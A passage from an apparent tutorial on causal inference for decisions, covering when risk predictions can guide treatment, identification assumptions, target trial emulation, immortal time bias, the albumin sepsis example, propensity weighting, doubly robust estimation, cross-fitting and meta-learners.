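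Selecting which patients to study can create the same illusion. In several models built only on data from people with heart conditions, obese patients have a lower risk of death than others. Obesity is a major cause of heart conditions, so non-obese patients are more likely to have another, possibly more dangerous cause, which gaining weight would not remove.

The second approach, restricting the data, has mostly the same problems. If the PREDICT developers had used only people who took no blood pressure drugs, the model would still give the 75-year-old woman a risk of around 11%, since its data would come from the same relatively healthy people. Restricting the data to treated patients is also common. A systematic review of models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine does the work of the heart or lungs, found 58 studies. All of them used only patients who had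 received ECMO, though the main stated aim of 11 was to inform the decision to start it. These models can estimate the risk of death on ECMO for the kind of patient doctors already choose for it. They can't estimate how those patients would have done without it, and they may be wrong about patients whom doctors passed over for reasons not in the records. Restriction does work for records from before the treatment existed, when nobody could have chosen it.

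QRISK3, the English calculator with the 10% threshold for statins, is an example of the third approach. Its developers ignored statins that people started taking after the study began, so it estimates risk under current care. Suppose, for illustration, that people like a certain patient have an 11% risk if they never take statins. Half of them soon start, and statins cut their risk by a fifth, to 8.8%. The records would then show an average risk of 9.9%, and the patient would fall just below the threshold because other people took the drug. The distortion in the real calculator depends on how many people started statins and when. Asthma patients with pneumonia also looked safe because treatment had lowered their recorded risk.

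A high predicted risk under current care is also hard to act on. It may suggest that the patient needs more aggressive treatment, but the model does not estimate the risk under that treatment. It may be unclear what "current care" was, since it combines the habits of many doctors over many years. Liu and colleagues add that a model trained on all past records can be very inaccurate after a reform or in a place that offers different services.

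### When the action can't change the outcome

These mistakes matter only if the action can change the outcome that the model predicts. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that many decisions resemble taking an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. In such decisions, the risk is the same under every action and under current care, so the treatment effect on that outcome is zero. The model only has to predict well, and its coefficients don't need a causal meaning.

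Medicine has some decisions like this. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* studies doctors who must decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic before they know whether the infection is bacterial. Let y be 1 if it is bacterial and 0 if not, and let d be 1 if the doctor prescribes and 0 if not. The part of the payoff that depends on the doctor is then

α × y × d − β × d,

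where α is the value of treating a bacterial infection and β is the cost of using one more antibiotic. Prescribing has no influence on y. Nobody knows α and β, so the researchers look for rules that treat as many bacterial infections as doctors do now while using fewer antibiotics. A rule like that is an improvement whatever the two values are, as long as each antibiotic has some cost.

The formula still contains an implicit treatment effect in α, which assumes that treating a bacterial infection is worth the same for every patient. If some infections clear up by themselves and others turn into sepsis, a rule could treat the same number of infections but leave out the dangerous ones.

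Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning* that people who act whenever a predicted risk passes a threshold usually assume, without saying so, either that the action doesn't affect the outcome or that they know how its effect depends on the predicted risk. Their example of the first assumption is hospital discharge, because sending a patient home typically doesn't influence how the disease develops. The pneumonia patients with asthma are an exception.

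A prediction can be enough for one action and not for another. American courts use tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. That prediction can be enough for choosing between jail and unconditional release. Many courts also use it to choose people for supervised release, which ranges from electronic monitoring to help from a counsellor. Supervision is only useful if it changes behaviour, so the court needs to know its effect. In data from Cook County, Illinois, Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision prevented slightly more missed court dates among riskier defendants, but its effect was also larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others. Choosing people by risk therefore didn't pick out those whom supervision helped most.

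Even in an umbrella case, the decision-maker has to know how much the action would help each person. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues simulated reassigning hip and knee replacements from the tenth of older American recipients with the highest predicted risk of death to eligible people of ordinary risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived through the year. A prediction of death isn't enough to judge this exchange, which depends on how much the operation would have helped those 38,533 people compared with the people who replaced them.

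### When risk can stand in for benefit

People also use risk to allocate many treatments that change the outcome. This makes sense if a treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion r, because it then lowers a baseline risk of p by r × p. A 20% cut lowers a 30% risk by six percentage points and a 5% risk by one, so ranking people by baseline risk also ranks them by benefit. If the side effects are as bad as an extra h points of risk, treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose baseline risk is above h/r. With h at two points and r at 20%, the threshold is 10%. A randomised trial can estimate r, so the model only has to predict p.

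The ranking can survive even if the proportion varies. Among the two hundred patients, the drug cut the risk by a quarter in severe cases and by half in mild ones, and the severe patients still gained more. But a constant proportion is only one possibility. Another common assumption, built into a simple logistic regression that includes treatment, is that the treatment multiplies the odds by a constant. (A 60% risk means odds of 60 to 40.)

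| Baseline risk | Gain if the risk falls by 20% | Gain if the odds halve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 2.4 points |
| 30% | 6 points | 12.4 points |
| 60% | 12 points | 17.1 points |
| 90% | 18 points | 8.2 points |

If a treatment halves the odds of a bad outcome, it lowers the risk by about twice as many percentage points for people at 60% risk as for people at 90%. A rule that treats the highest-risk people first would therefore start with people who benefit less.

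*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports a field experiment in which more than 53,000 American college students were studied to see whether messages encouraged them to renew their financial aid early. In one year, messages to everybody raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from an average of 37%. Targeting the students least likely to renew was detrimental, and targeting those in the middle worked best. The researchers estimated that sending messages to half the students, chosen by their preferred rule, would achieve around 75% of the gain from sending them to everyone. An American programme that required some unemployed people to attend training had a similar problem. It chose people whom a model expected to stay on benefits for a long time, but an evaluation by Black and colleagues, discussed by Liu and colleagues, found that this prediction was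 generally unrelated to how much the programme helped.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked at five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher baseline risk seemed to gain more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain, and the job training trial showed no trend.

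Sharma and Wilder then compared choosing people by baseline risk with choosing them by estimated treatment effect. With the characteristics that the trials had recorded, choosing by effect was clearly better only in the trial of class sizes. In the other trials, there was too little data, or the recorded characteristics were too uninformative, to predict who would benefit. To imitate a much better model, they also ranked people with the help of their actual outcomes. Choosing by effect was then better in all five trials, but this probably overstates what a better model could do, because some of the variation in people's outcomes is luck that no model could predict.

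The case for using risk is partly practical, since an accurate estimate of the second-best quantity can lead to better choices than a very noisy estimate of the right one. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) also says that risk-based rules compete well when samples are small or when risk and effect are strongly correlated. It lists as a further advantage that these rules don't need causal assumptions, but that is true only if the records come from a time or place without the treatment. Otherwise developers have to learn baseline risk from the people who happened to go untreated, as in the restricted version of PREDICT, and assume that the records contain every confounder.

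Some people would help those at highest risk first even if others would gain more, because they think the worst-off have the strongest claim. Liu and colleagues accept this as a moral reason, but want institutions to state it openly instead of assuming that helping the highest-risk people first is also efficient. Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong the preference must be for choosing people by risk to be better than choosing them by effect. Where choosing by effect worked at all, a policymaker usually had to care at least 4.5 times as much about someone at the 75th percentile of risk as about someone at the 25th.

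### Good decisions from inaccurate estimates

*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) makes a different argument against requiring accurate effect estimates. It is mainly about businesses deciding whom to target with offers and advertisements. These decisions depend only on whether the effect is above some threshold, so overestimating the effect on a person who is already above it doesn't change the decision. A large set of confounded records may therefore lead to better decisions than a small experiment.

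Suppose a treatment is worth giving if it lowers risk by more than two points, and it really lowers risk by five. The table compares three ways of estimating the effect. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and the calculation assumes this error follows a bell curve.

| Source of the estimate | Bias | Standard error | Chance of wrongly withholding treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
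| Small randomised trial | None | 4 points | 23% |
| Large confounded records | 3 points too high | 1 point | Almost none |
| Large confounded records | 4 points too low | 1 point | 84% |

The second row supports Fernández-Loría and Provost. The third supports McFowland (2022), who replies in *Commentary on "Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same"* that people generally can't tell in practice whether a biased model is pushing them towards or away from the right decision.

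A biased comparison can sometimes guide a treatment decision without an accurate estimate of the drug's effect, but only if we know how people came to be treated. If doctors gave a drug mostly to their sickest patients and it still looks beneficial, the bias is no reason to withhold it. If it looks harmful, we learn very little, because sicker patients tend to do worse anyway. If doctors had instead avoided giving the drug to frail patients, the bias would make it look better than it is.

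It also relies on everyone having the same threshold. A company can set one threshold for all its customers, and it loses little money when it misjudges customers close to it. Patients differ in how much they mind side effects, so a doctor who discusses the decision with them needs to know roughly how large the benefit is. Kern and colleagues consider a causal approach helpful but often unnecessary for music recommendations and marketing, and generally mandatory where safety, health or legal outcomes are involved. In those settings, they say, causal assumptions that nobody can verify should be a warning against using the system.

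### Does the decision need a causal model?

1. Will anybody choose an action because of the prediction? If it is only for planning beds or setting insurance premiums, risk under current care is enough.
2. Can the action change the predicted outcome? If not, an ordinary predictive model may do, provided that the records show the outcome for every kind of person the decision concerns.
3. Is the action worth about the same to everybody who has the same outcome? If not, someone has to estimate how its value varies, even in an umbrella case.
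4. If the action does change the outcome, have randomised trials shown how the benefit varies with baseline risk? If they have, a model of baseline risk combined with the trial results may be enough. If they haven't, the decision needs the risk under each action.
5. Did some of the people in the records receive the action, at the start or later on? If so, even baseline risk is a causal quantity, and the developers have to find out why those people received it.
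6. How wrong would the estimate have to be to change the decision, and in which direction is it likely to be wrong?

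## Designing the analysis before fitting a model

To estimate a patient's risk of death with and without a drug, a hospital has to use the records of people who took the drug and people who didn't. An analyst can infer the two risks from these records only by making assumptions about how people came to be treated. Statisticians call this step *identification*, and it comes before the choice of an algorithm.

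### Three assumptions

Let A be the action a person received, Y the person's outcome and X the person's recorded characteristics.

*Consistency with no interference* means that people who received action a had the outcome they would have under a, so if A = a, then Y = (Y under a). The action must therefore be well defined, and nobody's outcome can depend on what other people received.

*No unmeasured confounding* means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of action was unrelated to how they would fare under each action. In symbols, (Y under a) is independent of A given X, for every a.

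*Overlap* means that people of every kind the decision concerns had some chance of receiving each action, so P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every action a and every x found among those people.

| Assumption | Hospital violation | Court violation | Lending violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with no interference | The records list a drug but not its dose, which varied | "Detained" covers both two nights in jail and eight months | "Approved" covers loans at 9% interest and at 30% |
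| No unmeasured confounding | Doctors avoid giving the drug to frail patients, and nobody records frailty | The judge notices a supportive family in the courtroom | A loan officer has heard that the applicant's employer is about to close |
| Overlap | Nobody with kidney failure gets the drug | Judges jail everyone accused of murder | Software refuses every applicant below a certain score |

In *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) give hospital infections as an example of interference, because treating one patient can protect others. They also warn against adjusting for the dose as if it were a confounder, because the dose is part of the treatment and adjusting for it can hide the drug's effect.

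Under the three assumptions, the causal quantity equals one that an analyst can calculate from the records:

E[Y under a | X]

= E[Y under a | X, A = a] (no unmeasured confounding)

= E[Y | X, A = a] (consistency)

People with the same X would on average fare equally well under a whether or not they received it, so we can look only at those who did. Overlap ensures that some people at each value of X received a. This is why, in the example of two hundred patients, we could use the 45% death rate among treated severe patients as the rate we would expect if all severe patients were treated. Unrecorded frailty would make the first equality false.

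Overlap is the only one of these assumptions that analysts can test from the data, according to Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues' *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025; EHRs are electronic health records). The usual check is to train a model that predicts who received the treatment. A high AUC indicates poor overlap, because it means that doctors nearly always treated some kinds of patients and almost never treated others. A low AUC is evidence of good overlap only if the model is good, so Tjandra and colleagues recommend also asking the people who made the treatment decisions.

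Adding more variables to X usually makes unmeasured confounding less likely, but it can weaken overlap. If X includes hourly vital signs or the text of doctors' notes, almost no patient has a close match who received the other action. A randomised trial satisfies both assumptions by design. Some natural experiments, such as the random assignment of court cases to judges or a lender's strict score cut-off, let researchers estimate effects without assuming that there is no unmeasured confounding. Later sections discuss them.

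### Choosing the variables to adjust for

X should include the confounders but not everything in the records, and a causal diagram helps to decide what to leave out. Treatment and outcome can be associated through any path of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. For the two hundred patients there are two paths: drug → death is the effect, and drug ← severity → death is the confounding.

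Pearl's 1995 paper on diagrams gives a rule, the *back-door criterion*, for choosing a sufficient set of variables. The set must not include any consequence of the treatment, and it must block every path that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a path usually blocks the path. The exception is a *collider*, a variable caused by both of its neighbors on the path. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst adjusts for it.

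One kind of consequence to leave out is a *mediator*, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome, as lung disease was for smoking and covid deaths. In a study of whether pretrial detention leads to crime, losing a job because of detention could be a mediator.

Restricting a study to certain people can have the same effect as adjusting for a collider. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two kinds of knee replacement that included only patients who provided follow-up data a year after surgery. In an invented version, 200 patients are assigned by coin toss to one of two equally good operations. Each operation gets 100 patients, half of them frail. A year later, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others have trouble walking, so the rate is 40% for both operations. But one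 operation is exhausting, and 40 of its 50 frail patients don't return the questionnaire, while everybody else does. Among its 60 respondents, 6 frail patients and 10 others have trouble walking, a rate of 27%, so it looks better than the other operation. Returning the questionnaire is a common effect of the operation and of frailty, so studying only the people who returned it makes the operations look different even though patients were randomised.

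Tjandra and colleagues advise using only variables measured before the treatment. This rules out mediators and most colliders, but some pre-treatment variables can still be colliders. Suppose that patients who live near a clinic visit it more often and are more likely to be treated, and that an unrecorded illness also leads to more visits and raises the risk of death. Among patients with many visits, those who live far away are sicker on average and less likely to be treated, so adjusting for visits makes the treatment look better than it is.

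Adjusting for a variable that influences only the treatment, such as which doctor was on duty, doesn't remove any confounding and weakens overlap. Variables that change how well the treatment works are useful for estimating the CATE, as long as the treatment doesn't affect them.

Developers of predictive models tend to keep any variable that improves accuracy, and variables affected by treatment often improve it. Doutreligne and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, using data that included measurements taken after treatment. Its score on a standard accuracy measure fell by ten points when they tested it on measurements from before treatment, the only ones a doctor has when choosing a treatment.

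### Copying a trial that nobody ran

Researchers also have to decide whom to include and when to start counting deaths. In *target trial emulation*, they write the protocol for the randomised trial they would run if they could (the *target trial*), then follow each part as closely as the records allow.

Doutreligne and colleagues did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients need fluids, usually cheap salt solutions called crystalloids. Albumin, a blood protein, costs more but may keep more of the fluid in the blood vessels. The researchers used MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, to find out whether adding albumin saves lives.

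| Element | Target trial | Emulation with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with sepsis in intensive care | Adults who meet a standard definition of sepsis and have at least 24 hours of follow-up |
| Treatment strategies | Crystalloids with albumin, or crystalloids alone, in the first 24 hours | The same, according to what each patient received |
| Assignment | Coin toss | Adjustment for 24 recorded variables |
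| Start of follow-up | The coin toss | The first dose of crystalloids |
| Outcome | Death within 28 days | Death within 28 days |
| Analysis | Compare death rates in the two groups | Compare death rates after adjustment, using several methods |

Eligibility should depend only on what someone could know when a patient enrols. Requiring 24 hours of follow-up breaks this rule, since nobody knows on arrival who will die on the first day. The way researchers find patients with the disease can also cause bias. Doutreligne and colleagues give the example of billing codes. Because albumin is expensive, patients who get it are more likely to be coded for sepsis, while among other patients only the most severe cases are coded. A study that selected patients by these codes would overestimate albumin's benefit.

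A treatment strategy has to be specific enough for a doctor to carry out. According to the TARGET guideline, published by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, the description may need to include the dose, the timing and the allowed reasons for stopping. The albumin study's definition gives no dose, which makes the consistency assumption harder to defend.

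In place of random assignment, the researchers classify patients by the treatment they received and adjust for confounders. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects that the word "emulation" overstates the likeness, because observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). The lack of blinding matters less, because patients in a target trial generally know what they are taking. But Vart is right about random assignment, and carefully copying the trial's other elements doesn't make up for the lack of randomization.

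In a trial, follow-up starts when an eligible patient is randomised. Records contain no such moment, so researchers have to choose a starting point, called *time zero*. A poor choice contributed to the mistaken belief that hormone therapy protects women from heart disease. One influential study compared women already taking hormones with women who weren't, but women whom the hormones had harmed early on were less likely to be among the users. Other researchers reanalysed the same data, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who hadn't. They found a higher risk of heart disease among those who started, as a randomised trial had.

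The outcome needs the same definition in both groups, and researchers must be equally likely to detect it in each. This is easy for death but harder for a diagnosis that depends on how often people see a doctor. The analysis can estimate the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whether or not people stick to it, or the effect of following it throughout. Estimating the effect of following it also requires adjusting for whatever made people stop or switch.

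### Immortal time bias

Hansford and colleagues discuss a comparison between surgery within six months of a lung cancer diagnosis and no surgery. Patients in the surgery group must have survived until their operation, so statisticians call the time between diagnosis and surgery *immortal time*.

Suppose 200 people get the diagnosis, and surgeons plan to operate on a random half of them three months later. The operation has no effect. In each half, 20 people die in the first three months and 20 more in the next nine.

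| Group | People | Deaths within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery planned | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| No surgery planned | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Had surgery | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| Did not have surgery | 120 | 60 (50%) |

An analyst who sorts people by whether they had surgery would conclude that a useless operation halves the death rate, because the 20 people who died waiting count as people without surgery. Adjusting for confounders wouldn't help, since there are none. The same error can occur in a court study that compares defendants who finished a six-month counselling programme with those who didn't, if an arrest removes a person from the programme.

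Records seldom show what surgeons planned, but analysts can avoid the bias without that information. They copy every patient and enter one copy under "surgery at three months" and the other under "no surgery". Each group starts with 200 copies, and 40 of them die in the first three months. At three months, the analysts drop the copies whose records no longer match their strategy, which removes 80 of the 160 survivors from each group. To compensate, they count each remaining copy twice. In each group, 20 of the remaining 80 later die, which counts as 40 deaths and brings the total to 80 out of 200, or 40%, the right answer. In real data, people who have surgery differ from those who don't, so the weights must depend on patients' characteristics, and analysts must assume there is no unmeasured confounding.

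Analysts can also change the question and compare surgery this week with no surgery this week. They treat each week as the start of a new trial and pool the results. This is simpler, but it no longer answers the question about surgery within six months.

Hansford and colleagues collect cases in which correcting the study design changed the result. Most of them use the *hazard ratio*, which compares the rates at which people in two groups die or fall ill, with 1 meaning no difference. In a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, a design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, suggesting a large benefit. A better design gave 1.12, which was compatible with a trial. In colon cancer, shorter chemotherapy seemed to more than triple the death rate (a hazard ratio of 3.33), partly because patients who die early can't complete a long course. The corrected estimate was 0.96, the same as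 in a randomised trial, but its 95% interval ran from 0.43 to 2.14, so the exact match is partly luck.

A study found much lower odds of lung cancer among long-term statin users, with an odds ratio of 0.23. A later emulation found a hazard ratio of 1.02 for cancer. The studies differ in more than their design, so immortal time may not explain the whole gap.

These flaws are common. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, report that 70% of 200 sampled observational drug studies published in 2022 had at least one flaw caused by the researchers' design choices. Hansford and colleagues (2026) put the figure at over 75% for the same sample.

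### What changed the albumin estimate

In the albumin study, 3,559 of the 18,421 patients received albumin. They had worse organ-failure scores than the other patients (6.9 against 5.7), and more of them needed drugs to keep up their blood pressure (80% against 42%), yet their death rate was seven percentage points lower. Fewer of them had come in as emergencies (31% against 57%), and fewer had cancer. Many were probably recovering from planned operations and had a better outlook than their scores suggested.

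The table shows how the estimated effect of albumin on deaths within 28 days changed as Doutreligne and colleagues adjusted for more variables. Negative numbers mean fewer deaths with albumin.

| Variables in the adjustment | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | −7 |
| Age, sex, race, insurance and emergency admission | −3 (−5 to −2) |
| All except vital signs, laboratory values and severity scores | −2 (−4 to 0) |
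| All except antibiotics | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| All 24 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Randomised trial from 2014, for comparison | 0 (−5 to 5) |

The estimate also depended on how soon patients had to receive albumin to count as treated. On average, they started it 6.7 hours after crystalloids. The estimate was +1 (−1 to 3) with a six-hour window, 0 with a 24-hour window and −2 (−3 to −1) with a 72-hour window. The lower estimate at 72 hours is as expected from immortal time bias, because patients had to survive longer to get albumin late.

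The choice of statistical method changed the estimate even more. With all 24 variables and the 24-hour window, one method gave −8 using linear models and 0 using random forests, and another gave an implausible +67. The next section explains these methods.

The agreement with the trial is weaker evidence than it looks. The trial's interval runs from −5 to 5, which excludes the raw difference of −7 but not the −3 that came from adjusting for only five variables. Pooled trials give an odds ratio of 0.93, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.08. If 30% of patients would die without albumin, that interval runs from about 4.5 percentage points fewer deaths to 1.6 more. The researchers also knew the trial results, so they expected to find no average effect and used those results to judge which methods worked. Their diagram included confounders that the database lacks, and they relied on variables such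 as severity scores as proxies.

Doctors would use a model like this to decide which patients should get albumin, so the average effect isn't enough. Doutreligne and colleagues found a benefit for patients with septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis), for those aged 60 and over, and to a lesser extent for men. The result for shock matches a subgroup analysis of the 2014 trial, in which albumin lowered the risk of death by 13% for patients with shock and seemed to raise it by 13% for those without it, although the second figure could easily be due to chance. But Doutreligne and colleagues got their estimates from a linear model of how the effect varies. When they replaced it with a random forest, albumin seemed to harm every subgroup, which can't be right if the average effect is zero.

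### Reporting the choices

If such choices can change an estimate by several points, readers need to know which ones the researchers made. The TARGET guideline, published in the medical journal JAMA in September 2025, is a 21-item checklist. Researchers who follow it describe each element of the target trial and how they reproduced it with their data. They also state the assumptions behind each estimate, explain how they chose the adjustment variables, and report how the results change under other choices. To develop the checklist, Cashin and colleagues started with 44 possible items from a systematic review, narrowed them down with a panel of experts, and tested the draft on 108 people.

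The guideline covers reporting only, and Cashin and colleagues say it isn't a tool for judging quality or the risk of bias. A study can follow every item and still miss a major confounder. The guideline also doesn't cover emulations that use natural experiments instead of adjusting for confounders. The journal PLOS Medicine now asks that new submissions follow it, as Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference*.

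*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a 2026 systematic review, found that only 16 of 49 emulations reported using any reporting guidance. It also states that only 35% of emulation studies are registered, and recommends registering protocols in advance, as researchers do for trials. Registration would show whether researchers chose a treatment window and a list of confounders before they saw which choices reproduced a known trial result.

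## Estimating the effect of a decision

A good study design determines which patients to compare and which variables to adjust for. The analyst then has to calculate the risk under each action, either by modeling the outcome or by modeling how doctors chose the treatment. Newer methods combine the two, and some also estimate how the effect differs between kinds of patients.

We illustrate each method with the two hundred invented patients. Let A be 1 for patients who got the drug and 0 for the others, and let Y be 1 for patients who died and 0 for those who survived. Severity is the only confounder, so we know that 25% would die if everyone took the drug and 35% if nobody did. If something unrecorded, such as frailty, had also influenced the doctors' decisions, every method in this section would give the wrong answer.

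### Modelling the outcome or the treatment

*Standardisation* starts with a model of the outcome among people who received each action, m₁(X) for the drug and m₀(X) for no drug. The analyst uses it to predict the risk of all n patients under each action, including the one they didn't receive, and averages the predictions:

Risk if everyone receives action a = (1/n) × Σ mₐ(X)

For the 200 patients, the four death rates in the original table serve as the model, and the averages are again 25% and 35%. Epidemiologists call this method g-computation. With dozens of characteristics, the analyst needs a regression or a machine-learning model, which is less reliable for types of patients with few examples in the data. If every severe patient had taken the drug, a regression would still estimate the risk for severe patients without it, even though all the untreated patients in its data were mild.

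*Inverse propensity weighting* needs no model of the outcome. The *propensity score*, e(X), is the probability that a person with characteristics X receives the treatment. It is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones. The analyst weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the action that the patient actually received:

Risk if everyone is treated = (1/n) × Σ A × Y / e(X)

Risk if no one is treated = (1/n) × Σ (1 − A) × Y / (1 − e(X))

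| Patients | Number | Weight | Number after weighting | Deaths | Deaths after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 80 | 1.25 | 100 | 36 | 45 |
| Mild, treated | 20 | 5 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Severe, untreated | 20 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 60 |
| Mild, untreated | 80 | 1.25 | 100 | 8 | 10 |

After weighting, the treated patients represent all 200 patients, and 50 of them (25%) die. The weighted untreated patients also represent all 200, and 70 of them (35%) die. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes the weighted patients as a pseudo-population in which treatment no longer depends on the recorded confounders.

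The correction can be large even in an experiment, if some people had a higher chance of treatment than others. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) discusses a study of paid phone calls urging Americans to vote, in which the chance of getting a call varied. A comparison that ignores this variation suggests that a call raises turnout by four percentage points. One that accounts for it shows with high confidence that the effect is smaller than one point in either direction.

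Weighting can let a few patients dominate the estimate. Only one treated mild patient died, and that death counts as five. If this patient had survived, the estimated risk with the drug would have been 22.5% instead of 25%. If doctors had given the drug to only two of the 100 mild patients, each would have a weight of 50, and one death more or less would move the estimate by 25 percentage points. Analysts often cap large weights, which brings back some of the confounding, or drop patients with extreme propensity scores, which changes the group whose risk they are estimating.

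### Doubly robust estimation

A *doubly robust* estimator begins with the outcome model's predictions and uses the propensity scores to correct them:

Risk if everyone is treated = (1/n) × Σ [ m₁(X) + A × (Y − m₁(X)) / e(X) ]

Risk if no one is treated = (1/n) × Σ [ m₀(X) + (1 − A) × (Y − m₀(X)) / (1 − e(X)) ]

The difference Y − m₁(X) is the outcome model's error, or *residual*, for a treated patient. Weighting the residuals shows how far off the model would be, on average, for all 200 patients.

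A deliberately bad outcome model can illustrate the correction. It ignores severity and predicts a 37% risk of death for every patient given the drug and 20% for every patient not given it. With this model, standardisation would estimate that the drug raises the death rate by 17 percentage points.

| Patients | Deaths | Deaths the bad model predicts | Residual | Weight | Weighted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
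| Severe, treated | 36 | 29.6 | +6.4 | 1.25 | +8 |
| Mild, treated | 1 | 7.4 | −6.4 | 5 | −32 |
| Severe, untreated | 12 | 4 | +8 | 5 | +40 |
| Mild, untreated | 8 | 16 | −8 | 1.25 | −10 |

The weighted residuals of the treated patients sum to −24. Divided by 200 patients, that is −12 percentage points, which correctly lowers the estimate from 37% to 25%. The weighted residuals of the untreated patients sum to +30, or +15 points, which correctly raises their estimate from 20% to 35%.

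Now suppose that the outcome model is right but the propensity model is wrong and gives everyone a score of 0.5. Weighting alone would count every patient twice and return the misleading 37% and 20%. But the outcome model correctly predicts the 36, 1, 12 and 8 deaths in the four groups, so the residuals in each group add up to zero. The correction is therefore zero whatever the weights, and the estimates stay at 25% and 35%.

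With both bad models together, we are back at 37% and 20%. "Doubly robust" means that one of the two models may be wrong.

In practice both models are usually a little wrong, and doubly robust estimation helps then too. Suppose the outcome model predicts a 50% risk for severe patients given the drug, instead of 45%, and the propensity model puts their probability of receiving it at 0.75 instead of 0.8. Standardisation then estimates the overall risk with the drug at 27.5%, weighting at 26.5%, and the doubly robust method at 24.8%, compared with a true risk of 25%. The doubly robust error is small because it depends on the product of the two models' errors.

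### Cross-fitting

Flexible machine-learning models create a further problem when analysts apply them to the same patients the models were trained on. If a model memorises every patient's outcome, its residuals are all zero, so the doubly robust correction is also zero, even when the model predicts poorly for new patients.

*Cross-fitting* avoids this. The analyst divides the patients at random into, say, five parts, fits the outcome and propensity models on four of them, and uses those models to calculate predictions and residuals for the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been left out once, so that every patient's residual comes from models fitted without that patient's data, and then averages over all patients.

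Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, tested the combination in a simulation based on 9,915 real records. They simulated data in which eligibility for an American workplace pension plan raised a household's financial assets by about $6,889 on average, then estimated this effect 10,000 times with random forests.

| Method | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
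|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, cross-fitted | $47 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust, not cross-fitted | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome model only, cross-fitted | $595 | 83.4% |
| Weighting only, cross-fitted | $756 | 85.1% |

The comparison favors the last two methods because their intervals use the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which nobody would know in a real study. Cross-fitting improved these two methods only slightly.

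The estimate from cross-fitting depends on how the patients are randomly divided. Ahrens and colleagues also estimated how much a hospital admission raises out-of-pocket medical spending, using a panel of 656 American households. For one group, five random divisions gave estimates between $3,204 and $3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure with different divisions and reporting the median estimate.

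The choice of model mattered more, as it did in the albumin study. For the same group one survey wave later, the doubly robust estimate of the effect was $937 with random forests and $2,534 with simple linear and logistic models, using the same households. The standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, so an analyst who tries only one kind of model won't see it.

### Effects that differ between people

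A *meta-learner* is a recipe for estimating the CATE with any prediction algorithm. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) named several of them. Most of the differences between them come from *regularisation*, which simplifies a model or pulls its estimates towards an average to avoid fitting noise.

**The S-learner** ("S" for single) fits one model of the outcome with the treatment as an ordinary input. It predicts each person's outcome with and without the treatment, and subtracts the second from the first. This is standardisation without the final averaging, as *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) notes.

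If the single model is a plain linear regression on severity and the drug, it estimates that the drug lowers everybody's risk by 10 points. That is the right average, but the model cannot represent the fact that the drug lowers risk by 15 points for severe patients and 5 for mild ones. A more flexible algorithm could represent this, but may leave out the treatment if other inputs predict the outcome better. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 501 people in Miami, which tested whether a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people. The original researchers had found a clear average effect of 0.22 on their scale, with a standard error of 0.072. An S-learner built on random forests gave a much lower average and found almost nobody whose effect differed significantly from zero. People's earlier attitudes predicted their later ones so well that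 the trees seldom split on the treatment.

**The T-learner** ("T" for two) fits one model to the treated people and another to the untreated, then subtracts the predictions. This method always takes the treatment into account, but it can show differences that don't exist. Suppose a drug has no effect, so 60% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones die with or without it. Doctors gave it to 20 patients of each kind and withheld it from 500 of each. A regularised model pulls estimates towards the average of 35%, and pulls them further for smaller groups, for example halfway for a group of 20 and 4% of the way for a group of 500.

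| | Estimated risk with the drug | Estimated risk without it | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 47.5% | 59% | 11.5 points lower |
| Mild | 22.5% | 11% | 11.5 points higher |

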